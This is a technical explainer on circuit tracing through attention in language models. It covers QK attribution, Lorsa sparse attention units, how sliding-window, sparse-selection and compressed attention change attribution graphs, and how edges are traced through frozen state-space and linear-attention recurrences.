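Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use QK attribution, which splits an attention score into one term for each pair of query-side and key-side components. They sort the terms by size and read the labels of the largest. If each side has 100 active features, a bias and an error, one score has 102 × 102 = 10,404 terms. Errors matter more than in an ordinary edge because they enter on both sides. If errors supply 10% of what the head reads on each side, about 19% of the score involves an error on at least one side.

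Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which rotate the queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions. The split still works, because on a given prompt the rotation is another fixed matrix between the queries and keys. But the strength of a pair then depends on the distance between the tokens, and no feature in the list represents that distance.

### Finding the heads behind an edge

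An explanation of a head's score is useful only if we know that the head contributed to the edge we care about. This is hard to work out in a transcoder graph, because an edge between features several layers apart sums over every route between them. With 16 heads and the residual stream to choose from at each of ten layers, there are 17¹⁰ routes, or about two trillion, before we count the different intermediate positions a route could pass through.

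Kamath and colleagues avoid this by giving up transcoders for these graphs. They train a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge then splits into a part that stays in the stream, a part that goes through the feed-forward layer, and a part for each attention head. The last of these, which they call a head loading, is

zₛ zₜ (dₜᵀ W_O W_V dₛ) α(t,i)

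for a source feature s at position i and a target feature t at the reading position. Unlike a transcoder edge, it uses the target's decoder vector. The autoencoder's encoder is only a tool for finding activations and doesn't stand for anything the model computes.

They also tried putting dictionaries on the attention layers' outputs, and replacing attention layers with multi-token transcoders, whose features read from several positions. Both setups kept transcoders for the feed-forward layers, but errors built up from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the attributions. In the residual-stream version, the edges through the feed-forward layers are derivatives at the prompt and are no longer linear, so they may be hard to interpret or may not hold for other prompts.

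### What the method found in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In the earlier example, where the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", two sets of feature pairs led heads to attend to "Sally" and carry it to the end. One set favoured any name, and the other specifically favoured names of aunts and uncles. Heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name in an earlier step. A "first name" feature on "Sally" matched a feature on "Aunt" for titles that come before names, so heads copied the aunt information from "Aunt" to "Sally".

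To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally", but only in the keys of the heads they had identified. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. Leaving the values unchanged made this a more specific test than suppressing the features everywhere. They had to change 3–10% of all the heads, apparently because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. With the other heads' patterns frozen, they had to change fewer than half as many.

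A variant with "Aunt Mary Sue" shows why pairs of query and key features are more informative than separate lists, which would contain all the features but not show which ones work together. When the text ends after the second "Aunt Mary", the "Mary" feature at the end matches a feature for the token after "Mary", and the aunt-or-uncle features match each other. Cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of aunt/uncle", contribute little.

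In the multiple-choice example, "correct answer" features on the key side raised the attention score for option B. Part of this increase came from the query-side bias, so these heads tend to attend to correct answers in any context. Features that indicate a multiple-choice question strengthened this tendency. The researchers tested the mechanism by suppressing the "correct answer" features on B and adding them to A or C, and they say the results validate it. They couldn't determine how the model identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes obscured the inputs from the question.

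In one surprising example, Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow and answers "Yes". If the question says "red", it answers "No". Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question. In both versions, much the same features on "banana" fed the later features that led to the answer, but different attention heads carried the information. One set, which they call concordance heads, attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and another set, the discordance heads, did so when it didn't. An attribution graph that adds up all the heads would show similar inputs leading to opposite answers.

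They then changed only the queries of these heads, adding a "red" feature and suppressing a "yellow" one. The concordance heads attended less to "banana" and the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, apparently by recognising numbers that are 5 apart.

These are strong case studies because the interventions changed the answers as the explanations predicted. However, the researchers picked the prompts and labelled the heads by what the heads did on those prompts, and they expect the heads to do other things on other prompts. They also don't report how often the method gives a useful explanation, which Lindsey and colleagues did report for the original graphs.

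### Replacing attention with sparse units

QK attribution works with the model's original heads, many of which are hard to interpret. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, cite work that tried to interpret every head in GPT-2 and failed for more than 90% of them. They suspect the cause is attention superposition, in which one head does several unrelated jobs and one job is spread over several heads.

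Their substitute, low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, is to an attention layer roughly what a transcoder is to a feed-forward layer. It has thousands of small heads, and each reads along one direction w_v and writes along one direction w_o:

z_t = Σⱼ α(t,j) (w_v · xⱼ)

output = z_t w_o

Only the units with the largest z at each position stay active. Training minimises the difference between their summed output and the original layer's output. With the attention pattern frozen, a feature s at position j contributes zₛ α*(t,j) (w_v · dₛ) to the unit's activation, so the unit works as a graph node that takes input from several positions. A single unit also replaces the combined computation of several heads.

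| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Units active on each token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of queries and keys | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters in the original attention layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters in the Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

The units aren't fully independent, because groups of 64 or 128 share their queries and keys and so have the same attention pattern. He and colleagues would have preferred to give each unit its own small query and key, but reconstruction became much worse when the queries and keys had fewer dimensions than those of the original head.

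In an ablation, Lorsa left about 11% of the variance in the attention output unexplained. A language model could explain Lorsa's units about as well as it could explain the features of autoencoders trained on the same outputs. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, the units did better in six, worse in three and about the same in 15. About half of the units came mainly from one original head, a quarter from two, and the rest from three or more. This supports the idea that some functions are spread over several heads, though these proportions depend on a rule that counts heads until they cover 90% of a unit.

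When Llama is given "36+62=", three of the finer units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more units identify 62 in the same way.

Most of the units never activate, which wastes much of the training. According to OpenMOSS's *Llamascopium*, the software page of the Fudan University team behind Lorsa, the team later traced such dead units mainly to the low rank of attention outputs and proposed a better initialisation.

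### Complete replacement models

In February 2026, the same team introduced complete replacement models, which use Lorsa for the attention layers and transcoders for the feed-forward layers. Apart from normalisation, every part that the standard method leaves unchanged then has a sparse substitute. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia could generate these graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small dense model. The name of Neuronpedia's page for one of the layers, *13-LLAMASCOPE-2-LORSA-16K-K64*, indicates about 16,000 units, of which 64 are active on each token.

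The graphs show attention units as triangles and transcoder features as circles. In Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention*, selecting a triangle lists the features that contributed most to its attention score, individually and in query-key pairs. Lorsa and QK attribution can therefore be used together, with Lorsa providing the heads and QK attribution explaining where they attend.

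Neuronpedia's launch post gives no fidelity figures for these graphs. Lorsa's error of about 11% is for single layers, so it doesn't show how large the error is when substitutes replace both halves of every layer. Errors could build up across layers, as they did in two similar designs that Kamath and colleagues abandoned for that reason.

### Cost and faithfulness

Lorsa uses about eight times as many parameters as the attention it replaces. For all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B, that is about 16 billion parameters, twice as many as the whole model has. QK attribution needs only residual-stream autoencoders, which already exist for some models with expert layers, including two in the Qwen-Scope collection. Reading its results still takes a lot of work, because a person has to inspect lists of pairs for each important head.

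QK attribution splits the attention score that the original model computed, whereas Lorsa learns its own queries and keys, which may not match the model's. When He and colleagues made Lorsa use the original queries and keys, the unexplained variance rose from 11.2% to 12.4%. They take this to mean that Lorsa learns something the original parameters don't contain. What it learns may be a cleaner version of what the heads do together, but it may also be a pattern that the model never uses. QK attribution is therefore safer for claims about why the model attended to a token, while Lorsa is more useful when the original heads are too mixed to label.

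Other methods don't require training a dictionary. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* introduces ACC++, which finds the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend to a token, using one forward pass and no replacement model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) also finds query-key features without training. Both methods need less compute, but their signals don't come with the labelled examples that make autoencoder features readable.

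*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead changes the model, training GPT-2 further so that most of its attention weights have no effect. On ten attribution graphs, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one to account for 90% of the attribution. However, the explanation applies to the retrained model, and GPT-2 is very small by current standards.

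### Competition between positions

Both remedies explain a score, but the head's output depends on the weight, which the softmax computes from the scores of all positions. This table gives invented scores for a head that reads the three options in a multiple-choice question.

| Query side and key side | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Choose an option" and "item in a list" | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
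| "Choose an option" and "correct answer" | 0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Query bias and "correct answer" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Choose an option" and "incorrect answer" | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Score | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Option B gets about 79% of the weight, but the terms in B's score don't fully explain why. The largest is the 2.0 for being in a list, which has no effect on the choice because all three options share it. B's score also excludes the "incorrect answer" terms, which belong to A and C. Removing those terms would leave B's score at 3.5 but reduce its weight to 69%.

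We can remove the shared terms by explaining the difference between two scores, as with the routing margin:

log α(t,B) − log α(t,A) = q_t · (k_B − k_A) / √p

This difference also splits into feature pairs. To compare B with all positions at once, we can differentiate log α(t,B) with respect to the query. The result is (k_B − k̄) / √p, where k̄ is the average key weighted by the attention pattern. Kamath and colleagues can compute the terms for every position, including the negative ones, but they have no automatic way to find the inhibitory terms that matter. Lorsa has the same problem because its units also use a softmax. Its units compete with each other as well, since a unit appears in the graph only if its activation is among the largest at that position.

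The average key can miss the strongest inhibition. If the "incorrect answer" term for A were −5 instead of −0.5, A would get only about 0.1% of the weight and would barely affect k̄, but removing that term would raise A's weight to 16%. Finding such cases requires checking positions that get almost no attention. For a 1,000-token prompt with 10,404 terms per score, this means checking about 10 million terms for one head at one reading position.

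## Long-context attention variants

Under full attention, a head scores every earlier token each time the model generates a new one, and the model has to store the keys and values of all those tokens in a KV cache. This cache takes up a lot of memory when a prompt runs to a million tokens. In response, developers have changed how attention stores, masks, selects or merges positions, and each change affects an attribution graph with frozen attention patterns differently.

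No one appears to have published an attribution graph that follows information through latent, content-selected or compressed attention. Shabalin and Piotrowski's graphs of Gemma 4 pass through layers with a 1,024-token window, but their prompts were short, and a window that covers the whole prompt behaves like full attention. The effects on graphs described below are therefore derived from the published equations and have not been measured.

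The table uses the same notation as the equations for attention heads, and a star marks a frozen value.

| Variant | What one head adds at position t | Extra constants to freeze | Effect on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | Σᵢ α*(t,i) W_O W_V xᵢ, over all i ≤ t | None | Reference case |
| Grouped-query | The same, with one W_V for several heads | None | None |
| Latent | Σᵢ α*(t,i) W_O W_U W_D xᵢ / nᵢ* | The latent's normaliser nᵢ* | Almost none |
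| Sliding window | The full sum, cut to the last W positions | None | Distant facts need several steps |
| Content-selected | The full sum, cut to a selected set S* | The set S* | No edge from unselected positions |
| Compressed | Σ_b α*(t,b) W_O Σⱼ mⱼ* ⊙ (W xⱼ) / n_b*, over blocks b and tokens j in b | Merge weights mⱼ* and a normaliser | All tokens in a block share one attention weight |

### Cheaper keys and values

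Grouped-query attention shares one set of keys and values among several heads, while each head keeps its own queries. The value path is as linear as in standard multi-head attention. Heads in a group copy the same information from a token and differ only in how much of it they copy and where they write it.

Latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in its V2 model, goes further. A matrix W_D shrinks the residual stream at each token to a short vector, the model normalises it, and every head computes its values from the result:

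cᵢ = W_D xᵢ / nᵢ,  vᵢ = W_U cᵢ

With nᵢ frozen, the two matrices multiply into one fixed matrix, and the edge formula needs no other change. If W_D maps a feature's direction to zero, no head in that layer can carry the feature to another position, so a researcher could rule out some edges from the weights alone.

Each key has two parts. One is computed from cᵢ without a position embedding, and the other is computed directly from the residual stream with the rotary position embedding. The attention score is therefore the sum of one term that depends on the distance between the tokens and one that doesn't. QK attribution could separate these two terms, which it can't do in ordinary attention.

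In *Through the Bottleneck*, S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026) tested what information survives the compression in latent attention. They trained a 114-million-parameter model that shrinks a 512-dimensional stream to 128 dimensions, then trained simple classifiers on both the full and the short vectors. At layer 12, the classifiers could tell whether a token referred to a character equally well from either vector (95.5%). Accuracy was lower on the short vector for token identity (73.4%, compared with 96.5% on the full vector) and for position sorted into 16 bins (21.7%, compared with 37.2%). Guessing the position would score 6.25%, so the short vector still holds a good deal of positional information, and the researchers' conclusion that it holds content and discards position is too strong.

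They also found that all five of the model's induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current text, were in layer 12. They suggest that the shared vector forces these heads into the same layer. But they compare their model with earlier findings on standard transformers, and a matched model without the shared vector would be a fairer test.

### Sliding windows

An attention layer with a sliding window of W tokens lets each position attend to itself and the W − 1 positions before it. Information from further back has to pass through intermediate tokens, where later layers pick it up. Across L such layers, information can travel at most L(W − 1) positions.

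Whether these stops appear depends on the type of graph. A transcoder edge sums over every route between two features, so when attention heads alone relay a fact, the graph shows a single edge and omits the intermediate tokens. Those tokens appear as nodes only where feed-forward features help relay the fact. A graph built from residual-stream autoencoders at every layer, like those Kamath and colleagues drew, would show every stop.

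Models can relay information this way, though some do it much better than others. DeLise and Cromelin (2026), in *Thinking Outside the Box*, hid a code in filler text and asked for it at the end, with four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%. They ran five models with a cache that held only the latest 512 positions. Just after the code left the cache, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered correctly 32% of the time, Qwen2.5 3B 47%, Llama 3.1 8B 82%, Mistral 7B 97% and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B 100%. When the models recomputed the last 512 tokens from scratch, which removes any relayed information, they scored close to chance.

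A harder version of the test put the definition of the code at least 512 filler tokens before the code, then pushed the code out of the window too. Muse Glimmer averaged 62.9% and Mistral 39.9%, while the other three models were near chance. Mistral and Muse Glimmer are the only two of the five whose published designs include sliding windows. Training with windows may have taught them to relay information, but the models differ in many other ways. DeLise and Cromelin didn't look inside the models, and they suggest using circuit tracing to find which tokens carried the code.

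Long relays may matter little in models that also have a path to the whole context. DeepSeek's newer models give every layer a sliding window and add a global branch to nearly all of them. Restoring the windowed part of the cache exactly would require reprocessing as many windows of text as the model has layers. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the report on the successor to V4-Flash, finds that reprocessing a single window causes negligible loss of performance. The model therefore can't be getting much of what it needs through long chains of windowed steps.

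Language models put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. These tokens are called attention sinks, and a windowed model's performance collapses when the window moves past them. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) describes the usual fix, which keeps the first four tokens visible to every position. A graph of a model with this fix can therefore have direct edges from the start of the prompt and none from the thousands of tokens between there and the window.

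### Selecting positions by content

Other designs choose what to read by its content. *Native Sparse Attention*, from DeepSeek, combines token compression with the selection of blocks of tokens, as *Layerwise Repacking* (2026) summarises it. Moonshot AI's Mixture of Block Attention (MoBA) also selects whole blocks. DeepSeek Sparse Attention selects individual entries with a small scoring network called an indexer. DeepSeek gives the score of entry s for the reading position t as

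I(t,s) = Σₕ wₕ(t) ReLU(qₕ(t) · K_s)

The sum is over the indexer's own heads. The weights w and queries q are linear in the stream at t, and K_s is a key for entry s. Ordinary attention then computes its own scores for the k highest-scoring entries and applies a softmax over those entries alone.

Choosing the top k is a discrete step, like choosing experts. *Native Sparse Attention* (2025) makes the same point about earlier designs that selected tokens by clustering or hashing, where no gradient flows through the selection. Freezing the selected set makes the value path linear again, but the graph then omits any entries that the indexer left out.

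The jump at the boundary can be larger than in an expert layer. Suppose entry s displaces entry r, and let o be the head's average value over the entries that stay. Write a_r for the weight r had before the swap and a_s for the weight s gets after it. The output changes by

a_s (v_s − o) − a_r (v_r − o)

In an expert layer, two tied experts have the same weight, which can't exceed 1/k. Here the tie is in the indexer's scores, but the attention weights are calculated separately, so an entry that barely qualifies could get most of the weight. Such cases will be rare if the indexer's scores usually agree with the attention weights, but the equations don't rule them out.

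To explain a selection, we can take the indexer score of the entry we care about and subtract the score of the last selected entry, as with a routing margin. Both w and q depend on the residual stream at t, so doubling that stream roughly quadruples the score. If we freeze w and the on-off state of each ReLU, the score splits into contributions from pairs of query and key features, as attention scores do, but this doesn't explain what determined w.

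The selections may take less work to explain than the number of layers suggests, because some layers share them. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, certain layers reuse an earlier layer's keys, values and selected entries, so one margin can cover several layers. In the second half of the model, the first selecting layer also limits which positions later layers can select. It might pick 2,048 blocks of 8 positions, and later layers then choose their 512 entries from those 16,384 positions. Those layers' global attention can't access a fact outside these positions, however relevant it becomes.

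### Merging tokens

Compressed attention shortens the cache by merging neighbouring tokens into one entry. In *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), DeepSeek V4-Flash has 41 layers with global attention. Of these, 21 select 512 entries with the indexer, and 20 read a cache that merges every 128 tokens. An entry for block b is

C_b = Σⱼ mⱼ ⊙ (W xⱼ), summed over the tokens j in the block

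where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The merge weights m come from a softmax over the tokens in the block, computed separately for each component of the vector. In V4's selecting layers, where the ratio is 4 to 1, each entry also draws on the previous block, so it covers eight tokens and each token feeds two entries. V4.1-Flash drops this overlap. Each query also reads a window of recent tokens that the model leaves unmerged.

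With m frozen, each merged entry is a plain sum over its tokens, so every token can keep its own node and edge in the graph. Tokens disappear from the graph if a researcher treats the merged entries as the starting nodes. The model, however, cannot read one token in a block and ignore its neighbour. A query sets one weight for the whole block, and the tokens' own streams and positions set the shares within it before any later question appears in the text.

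The merge weights need explaining as well as the attention score. The ratio of two tokens' merge weights in one component depends only on the difference between two linear readings of the residual stream, plus a fixed bias, so it could be a target in the graph like any other margin. The attention score takes more work to explain than usual. With about 102 parts on the query side and 102 for each token on the key side, the score for a merged block of 128 tokens splits into about 1.3 million terms, compared with 10,404 for a single token.

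DeepSeek V4 also uses each merged entry as both key and value. To change only the keys, as Kamath and colleagues did in the "Aunt Sally" test, a researcher would have to duplicate the entry and change only the copy used as the key. The model rotates part of each entry to encode position and rotates the output back, which makes the copied information depend on distance. On a given prompt, this rotation is another fixed matrix, so the path stays linear.

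V4.1-Flash changes which features a distant token can contribute. The model has 40 layers, and the global keys and values for layers 21 to 40 all come from the stream after layer 20:

C_l = H₂₀ W_l, for l > 20

Global attention therefore cannot carry anything the upper layers compute at a distant token to the end of the prompt. The model skips those layers for most prompt tokens, which halves the computation needed to read a prompt. A graph would need only half as many layers of nodes for those tokens.

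### A fact 5,000 tokens back

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 6,000-token prompt ends by asking where a meeting is, and the answer, Lisbon, appears 5,000 tokens before the end. A "Lisbon" feature on that earlier token has an activation of 4. Its weight to a "say Lisbon" feature at the end would be 0.5 if an attention head read from that token alone.

Under full attention, a head puts 60% of its weight on the Lisbon token, so the edge is 4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.2. This calculation uses one frozen attention weight, the 0.6.

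With a 1,024-token window in every layer, the fact can move at most 1,023 positions at a time, so it needs five steps and four intermediate tokens. If each step has an attention weight of 0.6 and nothing else changes the signal, the edge shrinks to 2 × 0.6⁵ = 0.16. Feed-forward features at the intermediate tokens could restore the signal, and the graph would then show a chain of nodes. If a tenth of each feature's input came from error nodes, only 59% of the influence on the last feature would trace back to the Lisbon token.

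The intermediate stops may be hard to identify. For any given choice of five layers, there are about 7.9 million ways to cover 5,000 positions in five steps of at most 1,023. A model could spread the fact over many of these routes, each too weak to survive pruning if the stops appear as nodes. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, however, every sixth layer covers the whole context and can carry the fact in one step. gpt-oss also has layers that can do this, whereas its layers with a 128-token window would need 40 steps, each in a different layer.

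For the top-k case, suppose a head reads only the 512 highest-scoring positions, including the Lisbon token. Under full attention, the Lisbon token had a weight of 0.6, the other 511 positions had 0.3 in total, and the rest of the prompt had 0.1. Dropping the rest of the prompt raises the Lisbon weight to 0.667 and the edge to 1.33. If the token then falls to rank 513, its edge disappears and the weights on the remaining positions roughly triple.

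| Attention | Steps | Edge from "Lisbon" | Frozen values behind the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1 | 1.20 | One attention weight |
| 1,024-token window, heads only | 5 | 0.16 | Five attention weights on each route |
| Top 512, token selected | 1 | 1.33 | One attention weight and the selection |
| Top 512, token at rank 513 | None | 0 | The selection |
| Blocks of 128, Lisbon's share one quarter | 1 | 0.30 | One attention weight and one merge weight |
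| Blocks of 128, equal shares | 1 | 0.009 | One attention weight and one merge weight |

If the Lisbon edge is missing, the model's list of selected entries shows whether the indexer left the token out or the head selected it and gave it almost no weight. The graph alone can't distinguish these cases. With merged blocks, a tiny edge may mean that the token got a small share when the model built the entry, long before reading the question.

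### How graphs grow with the prompt

The number of feature nodes grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Possible edges grow roughly with its square, because each feature can receive an edge from any feature in an earlier layer at the same or an earlier position. With N nodes there are about N²/2 pairs, and about half of them meet that condition. The cross-layer transcoder for Ameisen and colleagues' 18-layer model has 88 active features per token on average, which gives:

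| Prompt length | Feature nodes | Possible edges |
|---|---|---|
| 60 tokens | 5,280 | about 7 million |
| 600 tokens | 52,800 | about 700 million |
| 6,000 tokens | 528,000 | about 70 billion |

Pruning removes most of the attribution graph's edges, but only after the software has computed them, and the backward pass for each target node covers the whole prompt.

Long-context attention variants reduce the number of attention weights, but not necessarily the number of possible edges in the attribution graph. On a 6,000-token prompt, a full attention pattern has about 18 million weights. A 1,024-token window leaves 5.6 million, and keeping only the top 512 weights per token leaves about 2.9 million. For long prompts, both counts grow only linearly with length. But features can still influence each other through several layers. In a model with some global layers, nearly every pair of features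 that could have an edge under full attention still can.

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* reports the closest published test of sparse attention patterns, using a GPT-2 model that keeps only 0.22% of its attention connections. The rest contribute exactly zero, so the software can skip them when working out which heads carry an edge, and the time per graph fell from several hours to several minutes. On the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer, compared with more than forty in the ordinary model.

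We shouldn't expect as much from the selection rules in commercial models. A top-512 rule keeps 8.5% of the positions available at the end of a 6,000-token prompt, about 40 times the share that the sparse GPT-2 keeps. The GPT-2 experiment used 64-token sequences, which are too short for a top-512 rule to exclude anything. The researchers avoided a top-k rule because it gives every query the same number of connections, whereas their rule lets many queries have none.

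### What published tools do with long prompts

Most tools keep the prompt short. Neuronpedia accepted at most 64 tokens when it added graphs for Qwen3-4B in August 2025, according to Lin's *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (2025). Lin expected to raise the limit after some memory improvements. The site also added a scrolling view for graphs longer than 16 tokens because the nodes had become too crowded to select.

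*CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, ran the open-source circuit-tracer on Gemma 2 2B. It skipped every prompt longer than 550 characters and kept at most 8,192 feature nodes. At 88 active features per token, 93 tokens would reach that limit. On the 6,000-token prompt, 8,192 nodes would cover about 1.6% of the active features and could easily leave out a fact mentioned once.

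Another option is to trace fewer outputs. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) traces only selected tokens in a model's written reasoning and builds a compact graph for each sentence. However, each traced token can still depend on everything before it.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* reduces the number of sources instead. Its autoencoder reads the average of the residual stream over a whole turn of a conversation:

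x̄ = (1/n) Σₜ xₜ

A turn then has 128 active features at each layer, whatever its length. An ordinary autoencoder with the same setting would have 128 per token, or about 45,000 for a 351-token answer. The averaged features also describe some properties of a turn better. For the false statement that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9, the averaged features included one for incorrect answers to digit puzzles, while the per-token features covered only digits and numerical reasoning.

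Averaging is unsuitable for the Lisbon question. If the early part of the prompt is one turn of 1,000 tokens, a feature active only on "Lisbon" contributes a thousandth of its strength to the average. The study also included a nested autoencoder, in which half of the features learn to reconstruct the average and the full set reconstructs each token. Its per-token error was 0.167, only slightly higher than an ordinary autoencoder's 0.162. A graph could use the averaged features for most of a long prompt and per-token features where the answer seems to depend on a detail, but a researcher would first need to know where that detail is.

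## State-space and linear-attention layers

The recurrent layers that make up most of Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 move information between tokens without attention heads. Each layer updates its state at every token and computes its output from that state. We can still trace edges through such a layer by rewriting the recurrence as a weighted sum over earlier tokens and freezing the weights, as circuit tracing does with attention patterns.

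### Three ways to update a state

Mamba is the best-known state-space model. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, write its core for one channel, meaning one component of the vector inside the layer:

h_t = A_t h_{t−1} + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

The state h_t holds a few numbers per channel. A_t sets how much of each number is kept from the previous token, B_t sets how strongly the current token changes the state, and C_t sets how the layer reads the state. Older state-space layers used the same three matrices at every token, whereas Mamba computes them from its input. A step size Δ_t, also computed from the input, appears in both A_t = exp(Δ_t A) and B_t. The entries of A are negative, so with a larger step the layer keeps less of its previous state and adds more of the current input.

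Linear attention keeps the queries, keys and values of ordinary attention but drops the softmax. Its state is a matrix, a running sum of value-key products:

S_t = S_{t−1} + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

The recurrent layers of Qwen3.5 use a refinement called the gated delta rule. Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, gives the update, which in the notation above is

S_t = α_t S_{t−1} (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

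The forget gate α_t shrinks the whole state, and β_t sets how strongly the token writes. The term in brackets erases before the layer writes. To see this, suppose that k_t has length 1 and look up what the state holds under that key:

S_t k_t = α_t (1 − β_t) S_{t−1} k_t + β_t v_t

If β_t is 1, the new value replaces the old one. Plain linear attention would add the two together.

### The attention weights inside a recurrence

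Substituting each state into the next removes the state from the equations. The output becomes a sum over tokens, Σⱼ w(t,j) xⱼ for Mamba and Σⱼ w(t,j) vⱼ for the other two, with these weights:

- Mamba: w(t,j) = C_t A_t A_{t−1} … A_{j+1} Bⱼ
- Linear attention: w(t,j) = kⱼ · q_t
- Gated delta rule: w(t,j) = βⱼ kⱼᵀ M_{j+1} … M_t q_t, where M_s = α_s (I − β_s k_s k_sᵀ)

Ali and colleagues call the Mamba weights hidden attention. Unlike softmax weights, they can be negative and need not sum to 1. In Mamba and the gated delta rule, the weight on a token also depends on every token between it and the reading position.

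This example has three tokens, whose inputs or values are 4, 2 and 3 along the direction that a later feature reads. The Mamba channel's state is a single number, with B equal to 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 at the three tokens, A₂ = 0.8, A₃ = 0.5 and C₃ = 2. In the two attention layers, tokens 1 and 2 share a key of length 1. Token 3's query points along that key, and token 3's own key is perpendicular to it. The gated layer has β₁ = 1, β₂ = 0.5 and a forget gate of 0.8 at tokens 2 and 3.

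| Token | Value | Mamba: weight, contribution | Linear attention: weight, contribution | Gated delta rule: weight, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.40, 1.6 | 1, 4 | 0.32, 1.28 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50, 1.0 | 1, 2 | 0.40, 0.80 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.40, 1.2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Output | | 3.8 | 6 | 2.08 |

Running the recurrences step by step gives the same outputs. The Mamba state goes from 2.0 to 2.6 to 1.9, and C₃ doubles the final state to 3.8. The value the gated layer stores under the shared key goes from 4 to 2.6 to 2.08.

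### Edges through a frozen recurrence

If we hold the gates, keys and queries at their recorded values, the weights w*(t,j) are constants and the output is linear in the values. For a linear-attention head or a gated delta head, the direct edge from feature s at token j to feature t at the reading position is then

aₛ × w*(t,j) × (eₜᵀ W_O W_V dₛ)

This is the edge through an ordinary attention head with w* in place of the attention weight. For Mamba, the researcher also has to freeze SiLU's sigmoid factor and a gate. Before the state update, a Mamba layer mixes each token with the few tokens before it through a short convolution, a fixed weighted sum, and applies SiLU. After the update, it multiplies the result by the gate, which it computes from the current token. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, include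 most of these parts in the implicit attention weights and do the same for other recurrent designs such as RWKV.

Mamba also has a separate weight for each channel. Ali and colleagues compare a small vision transformer with 3 heads to a Mamba version with 384 channels, each the sum of several hidden attention matrices. Tracing a circuit doesn't require writing out these matrices, because one backward pass through the frozen recurrence gives all the edges into a target.

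Plain linear attention is in one respect easier to explain than softmax attention. Its weight is the dot product kⱼ · q_t, with no softmax to make it depend on other positions, so QK attribution would split the weight exactly into contributions from pairs of features. The gated delta rule loses part of this advantage because the keys of the tokens between j and t also affect the weight.

### What the frozen gates hide

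In the gated example, token 2 has an edge of +0.80 to the later feature, but its write also erased half of what token 1 had stored. If token 2 had written nothing (β₂ = 0, with the same forget gate), token 1's weight would have been 0.64 and the output 2.56. Token 2's write lowered the output by 0.48, yet the graph shows it as a positive contribution. A token that only erased stored content would have no edge.

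For Mamba, some of this may be recoverable from the equations. The exponentials multiply, so the fraction of a state entry that survives from token j to token t is exp(a (Δ_{j+1} + … + Δ_t)), where a is the corresponding entry of A. The logarithm of this fraction is a sum with one term for each token from j+1 to t. In the example, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 of token 1's write survives, and the logarithms of the two factors are −0.22 and −0.69, so token 3 accounts for 76% of the forgetting on this scale. Each Δ is a smooth function of one linear reading of the layer's input, so that reading could be a target node, like a routing margin. The erasing matrices of the gated delta rule cannot be split by token this neatly. None of the studies below tries either calculation.

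The state's fixed size can also make stored values interfere with one another. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, each head's state is a 128 × 128 matrix, so it has room for at most 128 mutually perpendicular keys. If a 6,000-token prompt wrote keys and values in random directions using plain linear attention, a typical key would overlap the query by about 0.09, and the unwanted values would add up to a vector about seven times as long as the target value. Forgetting and erasing reduce this interference, and real keys aren't random. Still, the frozen graph can split the output exactly into 6,000 contributions even where the model itself cannot separate them. Most of those edges would be too small to survive pruning, although together they could be large.

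### Tests of the frozen recurrence

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) froze parts of a state-space model a year before RelP did something similar for transformers. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a score backwards from the output to the input and requires each layer to pass on the same total that it received. Multiplying each input by its ordinary derivative breaks this rule at three places in Mamba. MambaLRP fixes SiLU and the final gated product with the same rules that RelP uses, and it fixes the state update by holding A, B and C constant.

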